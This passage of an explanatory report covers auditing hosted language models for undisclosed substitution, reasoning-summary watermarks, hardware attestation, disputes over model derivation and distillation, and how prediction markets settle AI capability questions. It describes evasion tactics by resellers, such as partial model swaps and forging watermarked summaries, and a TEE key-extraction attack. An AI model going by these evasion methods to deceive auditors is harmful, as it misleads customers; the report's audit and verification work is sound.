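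In controlled tests, the method caught all 155 substitutions of a cheaper or similarly priced model. It raised no false alarms in 16 tests of endpoints serving the claimed model, or in 28 more in September 2026. No false alarms in 44 tests is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. Once the questions are ready, an audit of GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67.

Fang and colleagues then audited 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of them advertised as Claude models. If all 28 had served the model they advertised, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would have flagged one or two. Two of the seven were close to the threshold, so the evidence against them is weak.

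The best evidence came from seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low price and a higher one. The test flagged the low-priced version on five platforms and the higher-priced version on one. A quirk in a platform's software would probably affect both versions, so customers who paid the low price were very likely getting something different. The researchers say that identifying what they got would take further independent evidence.

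Some resellers will try to evade such tests, for example by swapping in another model for only some requests. In simulations, two rounds of the *KBF* test caught this 95% of the time once a cheap substitute handled 15–34% of requests, depending on the models. For substitutes of a similar class, the share had to reach 22–55%. *AgentProv* (2026) instead offers a model several tools that do the same job and records which one it picks. A hidden system prompt changes a model's wording but should be less likely to change this choice.

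For a closed model, all these tests use the developer's own service as the reference, so they can't detect a swap made by the developer. If Anthropic or OpenAI changed a model without saying so, customers could check only by comparing its answers with ones they had saved earlier. Developers can also use one name for two models, as Meta did with the leaderboard version of Llama 4.

### A hidden mark in the model's text

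A model's identity is easier to check if the provider cooperates. In *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose putting a watermark in the reasoning summary, the short account of a model's reasoning that some services show beside the answer. The watermark is a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but someone with a secret key can detect. Putting it in the summary leaves the answer almost unchanged.

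Before the service launches, an auditor uses the key to choose a secret set of words for each model, covering about 30% of its vocabulary. A small add-on to the model makes it favour those words in its summaries. Later the auditor counts how many words *C* in a summary belong to the set, and compares the count with the average μ and standard deviation σ for genuine summaries of that length:

Z = (C − μ) / σ

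Suppose 100-word summaries from the genuine model contain 60 words from the set on average, with a standard deviation of 5 (invented numbers). A summary with 40 such words is four standard deviations below the average, a score of −4, which the genuine model would very rarely produce.

The team tested four small open models on mathematics, coding and general questions, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine summaries. The method caught all substitutions in coding, 99.9% in mathematics and 97.5% in general questions. The lowest detection rate for any pair of models was 87.4%. An ordinary text classifier given the same summaries caught only 52% of substitutions in general questions.

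Quantisation was again harder to detect. The method usually caught it in three of the models, but for the smallest, Qwen2.5-1.5B, it caught the 8-bit version only 11% of the time in mathematics and 4% in coding. Translating the summaries into another language and back lowered detection to 57% for the worst pair. A cheat who trained a substitute model on genuine marked summaries could get up to 63% of its forgeries accepted.

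The mark also applies only to the summary, so a provider could pass the test by having the advertised model write the summary and a cheaper one write the answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge this and say that proving where the answer came from would require something more, such as secure hardware.

### What secure hardware proves

A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. It can produce an attestation, a signed report of what is running inside. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes how to build a model service this way:

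1. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads. A hash is a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes.
2. The processor signs a report of the hashes with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
3. The program that runs the model computes a hash of the weights and refuses to continue if it is wrong.
4. The program creates its own encryption key inside the protected area. Customers check that their connection uses this key, so the provider can't divert their requests to another machine.

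A customer who makes these checks has strong evidence that a known program, using weights with a known hash, produced the answer. Quantised weights have a different hash, so this method catches quantisation, the substitution that output tests find hardest to detect. If the weights are public, the customer can compute the expected hash. If they are secret, the report proves only that the service uses the same weights every time, and the customer must still trust the developer that those weights are "Claude" or "GPT". An attestation also doesn't show where the weights came from, because a stolen or distilled model can be hashed like any other.

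Customers no longer have to trust the provider to be honest, but they have to trust the chip manufacturer, whoever checked the program's published code, and the physical security of the machine, which is usually in the provider's own building. In October 2025 academic researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, with which someone with physical access and inexpensive equipment could extract secret signing keys from modern server chips. A dishonest provider could use such a key to sign false reports.

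The protection slows a model only modestly. On one Nvidia H100 chip handling 64 requests at once, it reduced a small Llama model's output by less than 3% and lengthened the wait for the first word from 68 to 79 milliseconds. But providers have to choose to offer it. A reseller that swaps models has no reason to, and many honest providers don't offer it either, so its absence is weak evidence of cheating.

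### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

In South Korea, everyone knew which model they were looking at but disagreed about where it came from, so hardware attestation would not have helped. The government was running a contest to develop independent Korean foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other products build on. The five competing teams (Naver Cloud, Upstage, SK Telecom, NC AI and LG AI Research) had to develop their models "from scratch".

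On 1 January 2026, days before the first evaluation, Ko Seok-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, accused Upstage of breaking this rule by deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko's evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters. These parameters are multipliers that adjust the size of the numbers passing through each layer of a network.

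Upstage responded the next day with a public session in Seoul, which it also streamed on YouTube. According to Digital Today, about 70 people from industry and government attended. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed them the training logs and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Kim said a from-scratch model may borrow architectural ideas but not trained weights.

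Training logs and checkpoints are good evidence of whether a model was trained from scratch or built on GLM's weights. A model trained from scratch starts with random weights and makes very poor predictions at first, while one built on GLM's weights would make good predictions from the start. Faking a consistent series of checkpoints would be difficult. But the records came from the accused company, and an audience can't check much in one session. In a more thorough check, an outsider would compare the earliest checkpoints with GLM's weights, then resume training from one of them to see whether it leads to the next.

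Kim also answered a claim that Solar had taken its tokenizer, the list of word fragments that a model reads and writes, from another model. Solar's list has 196,000 entries, the other has about 150,000, and they share about 80,000. Kim gave the overlap as 41% of Solar's list. It is 53% of the shorter list, still below the 70% or more that Kim said is typical of related tokenizers.

On 3 January Ko apologised to Kim and others for the suddenness of the accusation, saying that its national importance had seemed to justify publishing it before further checks.

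### Why a similarity of 96.8% was weak evidence

Ko used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers, *a* and *b*, point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = Σaᵢbᵢ / (√Σaᵢ² × √Σbᵢ²)

LayerNorm multipliers normally start at 1 and stay positive. Suppose two unrelated models each have multipliers that average 1, with a standard deviation of 0.18. Because the lists are independent, the average of aᵢbᵢ is 1 × 1 = 1. The average of aᵢ² is 1² + 0.18² = 1.0324, and the same goes for bᵢ². So:

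cosine similarity ≈ 1 / (1 + 0.18²) ≈ 0.97

Two unrelated models would therefore score about 97%, almost exactly the figure in the accusation. Most of the similarity arises because both lists contain positive numbers of roughly the same size.

Subtracting each list's average first removes this effect and gives the Pearson correlation, which is close to 0 for independent lists. Sionic AI's *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* makes this correction. It also adds the comparisons that the accusation lacked, using INTELLECT-3, which its developer openly fine-tuned from GLM-4.5-Air, and Phi, an unrelated model from Microsoft.

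| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Phi and Solar | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM | Derived | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Microsoft's Phi had a higher cosine similarity to GLM than Solar did, so the accusation's reasoning would implicate Phi more strongly. Each list has 4,096 entries, so chance typically produces a correlation of about 1/√4096, or 0.016, in either direction, and 0.01 is well within that range. Solar's layers also resembled GLM's other layers (0.94) almost as closely as the ones in the same position (0.95). In a copied model, each layer should resemble its original clearly more than it resembles the other layers.

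Sionic AI gives its original similarity score as 0.99, while the press reported 96.8%. The difference hardly matters, because unrelated models also reach 0.99. A similarity score means little without comparable scores for models known to be unrelated.

The corrected figures don't prove that Solar is original. The disputed parameters make up about 0.0004% of the model, and a company hiding a copy could have reset them. Nobody had compared the other 99.9996%, so Kim was wrong to argue that the small share showed the rest was completely different. The training records were better evidence for Upstage than either side's argument about LayerNorm.

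Later in January the government eliminated Naver Cloud from the contest because its model used encoder weights from Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. An encoder turns material such as images into numbers that a language model can process. Naver Cloud had acknowledged using an outside encoder, so there was little to prove. The disagreement was over whether a model counts as "from scratch" if one of its parts was already trained. A rule listing which parts had to be trained from scratch would have settled this before the contest began.

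### A better test of weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal test, with the null hypothesis that two sets of weights are independent. A network's internal units have no natural order, so shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change how the model works. If two models are independent, shuffling one should leave the similarity between them about the same. If one came from the other, their units still line up, and shuffling breaks that alignment and lowers the similarity.

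The researchers tried this on 21 models with the same architecture, including 12 fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. All 69 related pairs gave extremely small p-values, meaning that independent models would almost never look so similar. A broader version of the test can compare models with different architectures and show which parts they share, so it would suit a case like Naver Cloud's. The tester needs both sets of weights, so an outsider can't run the test on Claude or GPT.

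### What can show distillation

Comparing weights won't reveal distillation, because the new model can start from random weights. It could pass every test for copying even if much of its ability came from the other model.

The most direct evidence is in the account records of the original model's developer. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It said it traced them partly through internet addresses and details of the requests. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people with alleged links to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API.

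The number of exchanges is weak evidence by itself, since a popular app that runs on Claude might also send millions of requests. Thousands of accounts sending nearly identical prompts, or asking Claude to write out its reasoning in a form suited to training, are harder to explain innocently. Even then, the records don't show what anyone did with the outputs. A company might collect them to compare products, or train a model on them and then discard it. Outsiders also have to trust records from a company that competes with the accused.

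Matching outputs can help show that two systems are the same model, provided the matches are unusual. In the *KBF* experiments, other models matched a reference model's answers on 78–96% of questions about common facts, so agreement on those proves almost nothing. Agreement fell to 44–79% on questions chosen to be distinctive. Shared wrong answers are the most useful evidence because different models are less likely to make the same mistake independently.

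But models can also resemble each other because they were trained on the same text. *TokenPrint* (2026) measured how much more similar models' outputs are than one would expect of any two models. Models in the Pythia family scored 0.43 with each other. GPT-NeoX-20B, from a separate project that used the same public collection of text, also scored 0.43 with Pythia, as did a model with a completely different architecture. Similarity to Qwen2.5-7B stayed between 0.05 and 0.10. An investigator who used only Qwen as a baseline could easily mistake the effect of shared training data for copying. A fair baseline would be models trained on similar data without access to the alleged source, but companies rarely disclose enough about their data to identify such models.

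A model that calls itself Claude or ChatGPT raises the same problem, since it may have picked up the name from public web pages.

A developer could get stronger evidence by watermarking the text it sends to suspicious accounts. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), by Sander and colleagues, showed that training on watermarked text leaves a detectable trace in the new model, even when only 5% of the training text was watermarked. If only certain accounts had received the watermarked text, the trace would link them to the new model, unless someone had published the text online and the model had learned from that copy.

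### The accusation against six Chinese companies

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory on distillation. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (the company behind GLM). According to CyberScoop, the agencies said the six had used billions of tokens across millions of exchanges with American models. They called distillation "the core" of the companies' AI development strategy.

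The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how the requests were disguised. American developers can compare these details with their own logs. Everyone else has only the agencies' description of the evidence and would need the account records to check it.

The U.S. agencies' two main claims about the six Chinese AI companies need different evidence. Account records can support the claim that the companies extracted outputs on a large scale. Showing that distillation is the "core" of their strategy would require knowing how much of their training data came from American models and how much that data improved the results. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic has separately attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories,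 but that neither set of disclosures measures how much distillation matters to China's AI sector as a whole. If the agencies relied on Anthropic's records, their accusation adds little evidence to Anthropic's.

China had already rejected similar charges. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation in April, and that its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, argued that the abilities of distilled models might not last. TechRadar reported that spring that the Chinese embassy in Washington had denied the accusations and said that Beijing "attaches great importance" to protecting intellectual property. In talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation itself as a standard technique, according to a Reuters report of November 2026. Distillation is common and not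 illegal in itself, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competing ones.

Reuters also found disagreement about how much distillation has helped Chinese models narrow the gap. One unnamed American official said that Washington sees it as the main reason, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the American outputs and compare the results, but only the accused companies have the data to do that.

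## How are forecasting questions and contracts about AI capability settled?

A forecasting platform would avoid asking how much distillation helped Chinese models, because outsiders can't run the experiment that would show it. It would instead ask a question that can be settled from a published document, such as whether the US Commerce Department will add Moonshot to its list of restricted companies by 30 June 2027. The platform can settle that question even if nobody learns how Moonshot trained Kimi K3.

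A well-written question specifies five things before anyone makes a forecast: the event, the deadline, the resolution source, a fallback in case the source fails, and who settles disputes. In the Moonshot example, the event is the company's addition to the list. The source could be the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and the fallback a notice on the department's website. A question's rules, not its title, determine who gets paid, so Polymarket, one of the two largest prediction markets, advises traders to read them.

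### Who decides the answer

Kalshi, the other large prediction market, is an American exchange that files its contract terms with the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal regulator of futures markets. A contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 70%. Kalshi's staff decide whether the event happened.

Polymarket leaves the decision to its users. Anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. If nobody objects within two hours, the market pays out and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. An objector must post a bond of the same size, and the first objection leads to a new proposal. If someone objects again, the question goes to people who hold a digital currency called UMA. They can debate the evidence for 24 to 48 hours before a vote that takes about 48 more.

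Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains that when a vote settles a Polymarket contract, voters on the losing side forfeit currency to the winners. This rewards people for voting as they expect others to vote, which usually but not always means voting for the true answer. In March 2025, traders who had bet that Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States pushed a vote towards Yes, although the apparent agreement had collapsed. A Polymarket employee recommended No with two minutes left, then switched to Yes on seeing that it was too late to change the result, and the final vote was 99% Yes.

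Some voters also have money at stake. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* reports a Wall Street Journal analysis that linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. Ten wallets held more than half the voting power in most disputes. According to Webull, Polymarket told the Journal that only 0.2% of its contracts go to a vote.

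The bonds do little to discourage a large trader from disputing a correct answer. Suppose someone holds shares that will pay $100,000 if a dispute succeeds and nothing otherwise, and must risk two bonds totaling $1,500. With a 2% chance of success, the expected gain is $2,000 and the expected loss is $1,470, so the dispute is worth trying.

On Metaculus, forecasters earn points for accuracy instead of betting money. The site's administrators settle each question by applying its written criteria. They can resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if the question is flawed. Either way, it doesn't count toward anyone's score. An exchange has less freedom to do this because it has to pay out its customers' money.

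### The "best AI model" markets

Traders on Kalshi and Polymarket bet on which company or model will be "best" on a given date. Both platforms settle these bets using Arena's text leaderboard, which ranks models by visitors' votes. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) puts trading in Polymarket's monthly market at $36 million for December 2025 and $4.2 million for October 2026. DeFi Rate also promotes the platforms' sign-up offers.

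Kalshi's *TOPMODEL* contract pays if a named model is top by "Rank (UB)", short for upper bound, at 10 a.m. Eastern time on the chosen date. Arena calculates a model's rank by counting the models that score higher by more than the margins of error, then adding one. On 24 November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a score of 1,539 and its sister model Argon had 1,528. If each score had a margin of eight points (an invented figure), Carbon's true score could be as low as 1,531 and Argon's as high as 1,536. The ranges overlap, so both models would rank first.

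Kalshi's rules break such a tie by the higher Arena score, then by the number of votes, then by the earlier release date. Robinhood's *Best AI at the end of 2025* describes an older contract on which every option would resolve to No if two models tied. Kalshi's *TOPAI*, an older contract on companies, also pays nothing if a company's model ties with another. Read literally, both rules would pay nothing on a bet on Google if two of Google's own models tied for first place.

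Polymarket has changed its rules too. Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?* reproduces terms that rank models by the Score column. Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1* shows that two weeks later Polymarket was using the Rank column and breaking ties by score. If Arena calculates Rank as described above, the change can't affect who wins, because no model can beat the one with the highest score by more than the margins of error. The highest-scoring model therefore always ranks first, and it wins any tie on score.

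| Contract | What has to come first | Column | Tie-break | Time of check (Eastern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, December 2026 | A named model | Rank (UB) | Higher score, then more votes, then earlier release | 10 a.m. |
| Kalshi's TOPAI | Any model from the company, on any day before the deadline | Overall ranking (UB) | None; a tie doesn't pay | 10 a.m. daily |
| Polymarket, 17 April 2026 | A named model | Score | Alphabetical order of models | Noon |
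| Polymarket, December 2026 | Any eligible model from the company | Rank | Higher score, including unrounded digits, then alphabetical order of companies | Noon |

The December contracts use the leaderboard with style control off, so long or heavily formatted answers keep whatever advantage they have with voters. This setting appears in the description traders see but not in Kalshi's filed terms. Polymarket has also run markets with style control on, according to Accrue, so two companies could each have the "best" model at once.

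The platforms also handle outages differently. If Arena is down at noon on 31 December, Polymarket will wait and use the first check after it returns. If the leaderboard is permanently unavailable, the December market resolves to "Other". According to Polymarket Explorer's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?*, the annual market would instead switch to another resolution source. Someone who bet on Google in both markets could therefore lose the December bet and win the annual one on the same facts. If Kalshi can't establish a result, its terms let it determine the payouts itself.

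### Two checks on the same day

Suppose Carbon leads the table at 10 a.m. on 31 December, and at 11 a.m. Arena adds a new Claude model that takes first place. If both platforms apply their rules correctly, Kalshi's contract on Carbon pays $1, but at noon Polymarket's contract on Google pays nothing and its contract on Anthropic pays $1.

Different check times can ruin a bet that looks safe. A trader might buy No on Google's model Carbon at Kalshi for 8 cents and Yes on Google at Polymarket for 90 cents. She reasons that Polymarket will pay her if Google is first and Kalshi will pay her if it isn't, so she will get at least $1 for 98 cents. But Carbon was first when Kalshi checked at 10 a.m., and Google wasn't first when Polymarket checked at noon, so both contracts expire worthless.

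Polymarket and Kalshi can also produce different results when the table has not changed, because Kalshi lists only some models. In October 2026, Polymarket paid out on Google, while all three models listed on Kalshi lost. In September, Polymarket had paid out on Anthropic, and every model listed on Kalshi had also lost. Someone who saw only Kalshi's results might think that no model had come first.

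A payout on Google is therefore good evidence that a Google model topped one table at one moment, but much weaker evidence that Google had the best model. In an analysis of prediction markets for Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus doubts that anyone choosing a supplier would learn much from these contracts. He objects that they cover short periods and rely on votes instead of objective task scores. He also found that more heavily traded markets were more accurate only if they lasted at least 90 days, and most weekly and monthly AI markets are shorter than that.

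### When someone can influence the source

A developer's staff know when it will release a model, and Arena's staff may see votes on a new model before the public does. Solflare's *Which companies will have a top-ranked AI model this year?* (2026) says that Kalshi bars Arena's employees and anyone with material inside information from trading in one such market. Insider trading hurts other traders, but it can make the price a better forecast, as Astral Codex Ten points out.

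Changing the source itself is worse, because it corrupts the answer as well as the bets. Polymarket took bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, with maps from the Institute for the Study of War as the named source. Hours before the deadline, a map showed a Russian advance that had not happened. Polymarket resolved the question to Yes, and the advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit "unapproved" and dismissed a staff member. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of past decisions, advises voters to disregard a source they suspect someone has manipulated, but this helps only if they suspect it in time.

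A developer could influence a market that settles on the Arena leaderboard by submitting a version of its model tuned to please voters, as Meta did with Llama 4. According to Polymarket Explorer, Polymarket's rules for a question about the next xAI model use the highest-scoring variant if several appear, and require the model to be publicly accessible. If the ordinary version were public but the tuned variant were available only on Arena, traders could dispute whether the variant qualified.

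### Did an AI win the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad?

On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei, a researcher at OpenAI, announced that an experimental model had performed at gold-medal level on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* quotes Wei as saying that the model worked in two 4.5-hour sessions with no tools or internet access. OpenAI had recruited former medallists to grade the proofs.

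Google announced its result two days later. Both companies' models scored 35 out of 42 and solved the same five problems (Willison, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). The evidence for Google's result was stronger because the Olympiad's coordinators had graded its model's answers.

The choice of grader mattered because 35 was the lowest score that earned gold. The five proofs had each received the full seven points, so losing a point on any of them would have lowered the result to silver. If a stricter grader had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of taking a point off any given proof, the chance of losing gold would have been about 23%. OpenAI reduced this uncertainty by publishing the proofs for others to check.

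Forecasting questions about whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad resolved differently depending on the evidence they required. On Manifold, a play-money site where the person who writes a question usually settles it, *Will an AI get gold on this Olympiad by the end* resolved to Yes for the Mathematical Olympiad. *Will an AI publicly accessible before IMO 2025 get the gold medal* (2025) resolved to No on 29 July. It required credible evidence that people outside the laboratory had run the model and produced the solutions. A third question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math Olympiad*, required the AI to keep to the contestants' time limits and "reliable publications" to report the result within a month. It is unclear whether a newspaper repeating a company's announcement would meet the publication requirement.

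Polymarket's version attracted about $1 million in trading. Under its rules, Yes would pay out if "any AI gets a gold medal" by the end of 2025, with the IMO Grand Challenge and the Artificial Intelligence Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) as resolution sources. Traders holding Yes could cite two gold-level scores, one officially graded, while those holding No could argue that the Olympiad awards medals only to students and that neither source had declared a winner. Both challenges were meant for openly available systems, but the companies' models were secret.

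The No side interpreted the rules better, though the Yes side's interpretation was closer to the question most people wanted answered. No traded at 99.9 cents in the last trades shown on Polymarket Explorer, so traders had stopped expecting the companies' results to count.

Polymarket used the same wording and sources for its 2026 market, *AI wins IMO gold medal in 2026?*. According to the summary on the market's page, official graders verified perfect scores in July by models from the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu. Yes was still trading at 15–22 cents in August. With about $10,000 traded, the price is weak evidence of what informed people believed, but it fits the 2025 precedent. It would be a badly misleading estimate of the probability that an AI could do Olympiad mathematics.

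Metaculus' *When will a publicly-available LLM achieve gold on the International Math Olympiad?* (2024) avoids some of this confusion by specifying in the title that the model must be publicly available. Its 21 forecasters gave a median date of 1 December 2025. The July announcements could not settle the question by themselves because neither model was available to the public.

Even an undisputed gold medal would have been poor evidence of progress. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than anything they had solved. The contest happened to include almost no problems between those two levels, where a solution would have shown a new ability.

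### A named source or credible reporting

Markets that name a source settle quickly and predictably, as long as the source covers the event people care about. Many Polymarket rules instead accept "a consensus of credible reporting". That standard would have suited the Olympiad question, since news organisations covered the results within days, but it can cause other kinds of dispute.

Polymarket's best-known dispute was over whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Traders bet more than $100 million on versions of the question. At first most news organisations avoided calling his jacket a suit, and UMA voters decided against Yes. Later, more reports used the word. Voters changed sides several times before settling on No. Everyone could see the photographs throughout, and the argument was about whether to call the clothes a suit.

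Voters have also applied the standard unevenly. The contracts on a motor race and on New York's Democratic mayoral primary both allowed them to rely on credible reporting. According to Polymarket Guide, they insisted on official confirmation for the race but accepted news reports for the election. A trader therefore has to predict both what will happen and how voters will read the rule.

AI releases raise similar problems. Polymarket users could bet on whether xAI would release its model Grok 4 by 30 September 2025. Subscribers in Japan could use the model shortly before xAI officially announced it in July. Polymarket Guide's archive treats this early access as a public launch, because anyone willing to pay could get it. The bet would have resolved Yes either way, since both events came before the deadline. But if the deadline had fallen between them, the bet would have resolved Yes on evidence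 from users, without an official announcement.

Naming a source carries another risk when a question stays open for years. In 2020 Metaculus opened a question about when someone would announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The criteria required one system to do four things:

- pass a Turing test (a test of whether judges can tell a program from a person in conversation) of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize
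- score at least 90% on a difficult test of what pronouns refer to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data
- learn the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play

These criteria have become hard to apply, though they seemed concrete at the time. The Loebner contest was last held in 2019, so an administrator has to imagine who would have won it. Models trained on much of the web have probably seen more than ten SAT exams, but outsiders can't check without the developer's training data. Few developers have a reason to spend 100 hours teaching a general model an old video game. OpenAI's October mathematics results provide no evidence on the video game criterion.

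An administrator could apply the criteria literally. That is fair to forecasters who read them closely, but it may give a date years after most people think such a system arrived. Substituting modern tests would bring the answer closer to the original intent, but would change the question after thousands of people have answered it. It would be better to say at the outset who may replace a test that stops working, and on what grounds.

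### The panel that was to verify AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI faced the same problem with far more money at stake. Their agreements limited some of Microsoft's rights once OpenAI achieved artificial general intelligence (AGI). The original 2019 contract became public in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026).

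"Most" in that definition could mean most occupations, most working hours or most wages. A system that beat people at every office job but couldn't lay bricks might meet the definition by one measure but not another. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, recounts a report that OpenAI and Microsoft adopted a financial test in 2023. Under that test, OpenAI would reach AGI when it had developed systems able to generate about $100 billion in total profits for its earliest investors.

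Profit is easier to measure than superiority over human workers, but it is a poor measure of intelligence, since a modest product with enough customers could earn $100 billion. Under the reported wording, the test also involved more than accounting. The systems had to have the *ability* to generate the profits, so OpenAI could have offered a sales forecast as evidence, and Microsoft could have disputed it.

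OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, and Microsoft reportedly worried that it would declare AGI too early, according to Fortune (2025). On 28 October, OpenAI (2025) announced new terms requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that verification or through 2030, whichever came first.

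These terms effectively put the burden of proof on OpenAI. If the panel couldn't agree, the payments would continue and Microsoft would lose nothing. The research rights had a deadline and would end even if the panel never reached a decision, but the announcement mentioned no such date for the revenue share.

The announcement did not name the panel's members, its criteria or the evidence it would consider. A panel applying the 2019 definition would have needed a representative sample of paid work, results from skilled people on the same tasks, and records of how much help the system received. It would also have needed access to the model, because OpenAI stood to gain from the outcome and would have produced any test results it supplied. Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work gave only a rough comparison of models within one organisation, while the panel's question covered the whole economy.

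The panel apparently never had to decide anything. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it were unchanged. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, both concluded that the AGI clause was gone.

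That is the most natural reading, since the payments now depend on a date and a sum of money, which an accountant can check. But the April announcement doesn't mention the panel or Microsoft's rights to the research methods, so the panel could still have a role in that part of the contract.
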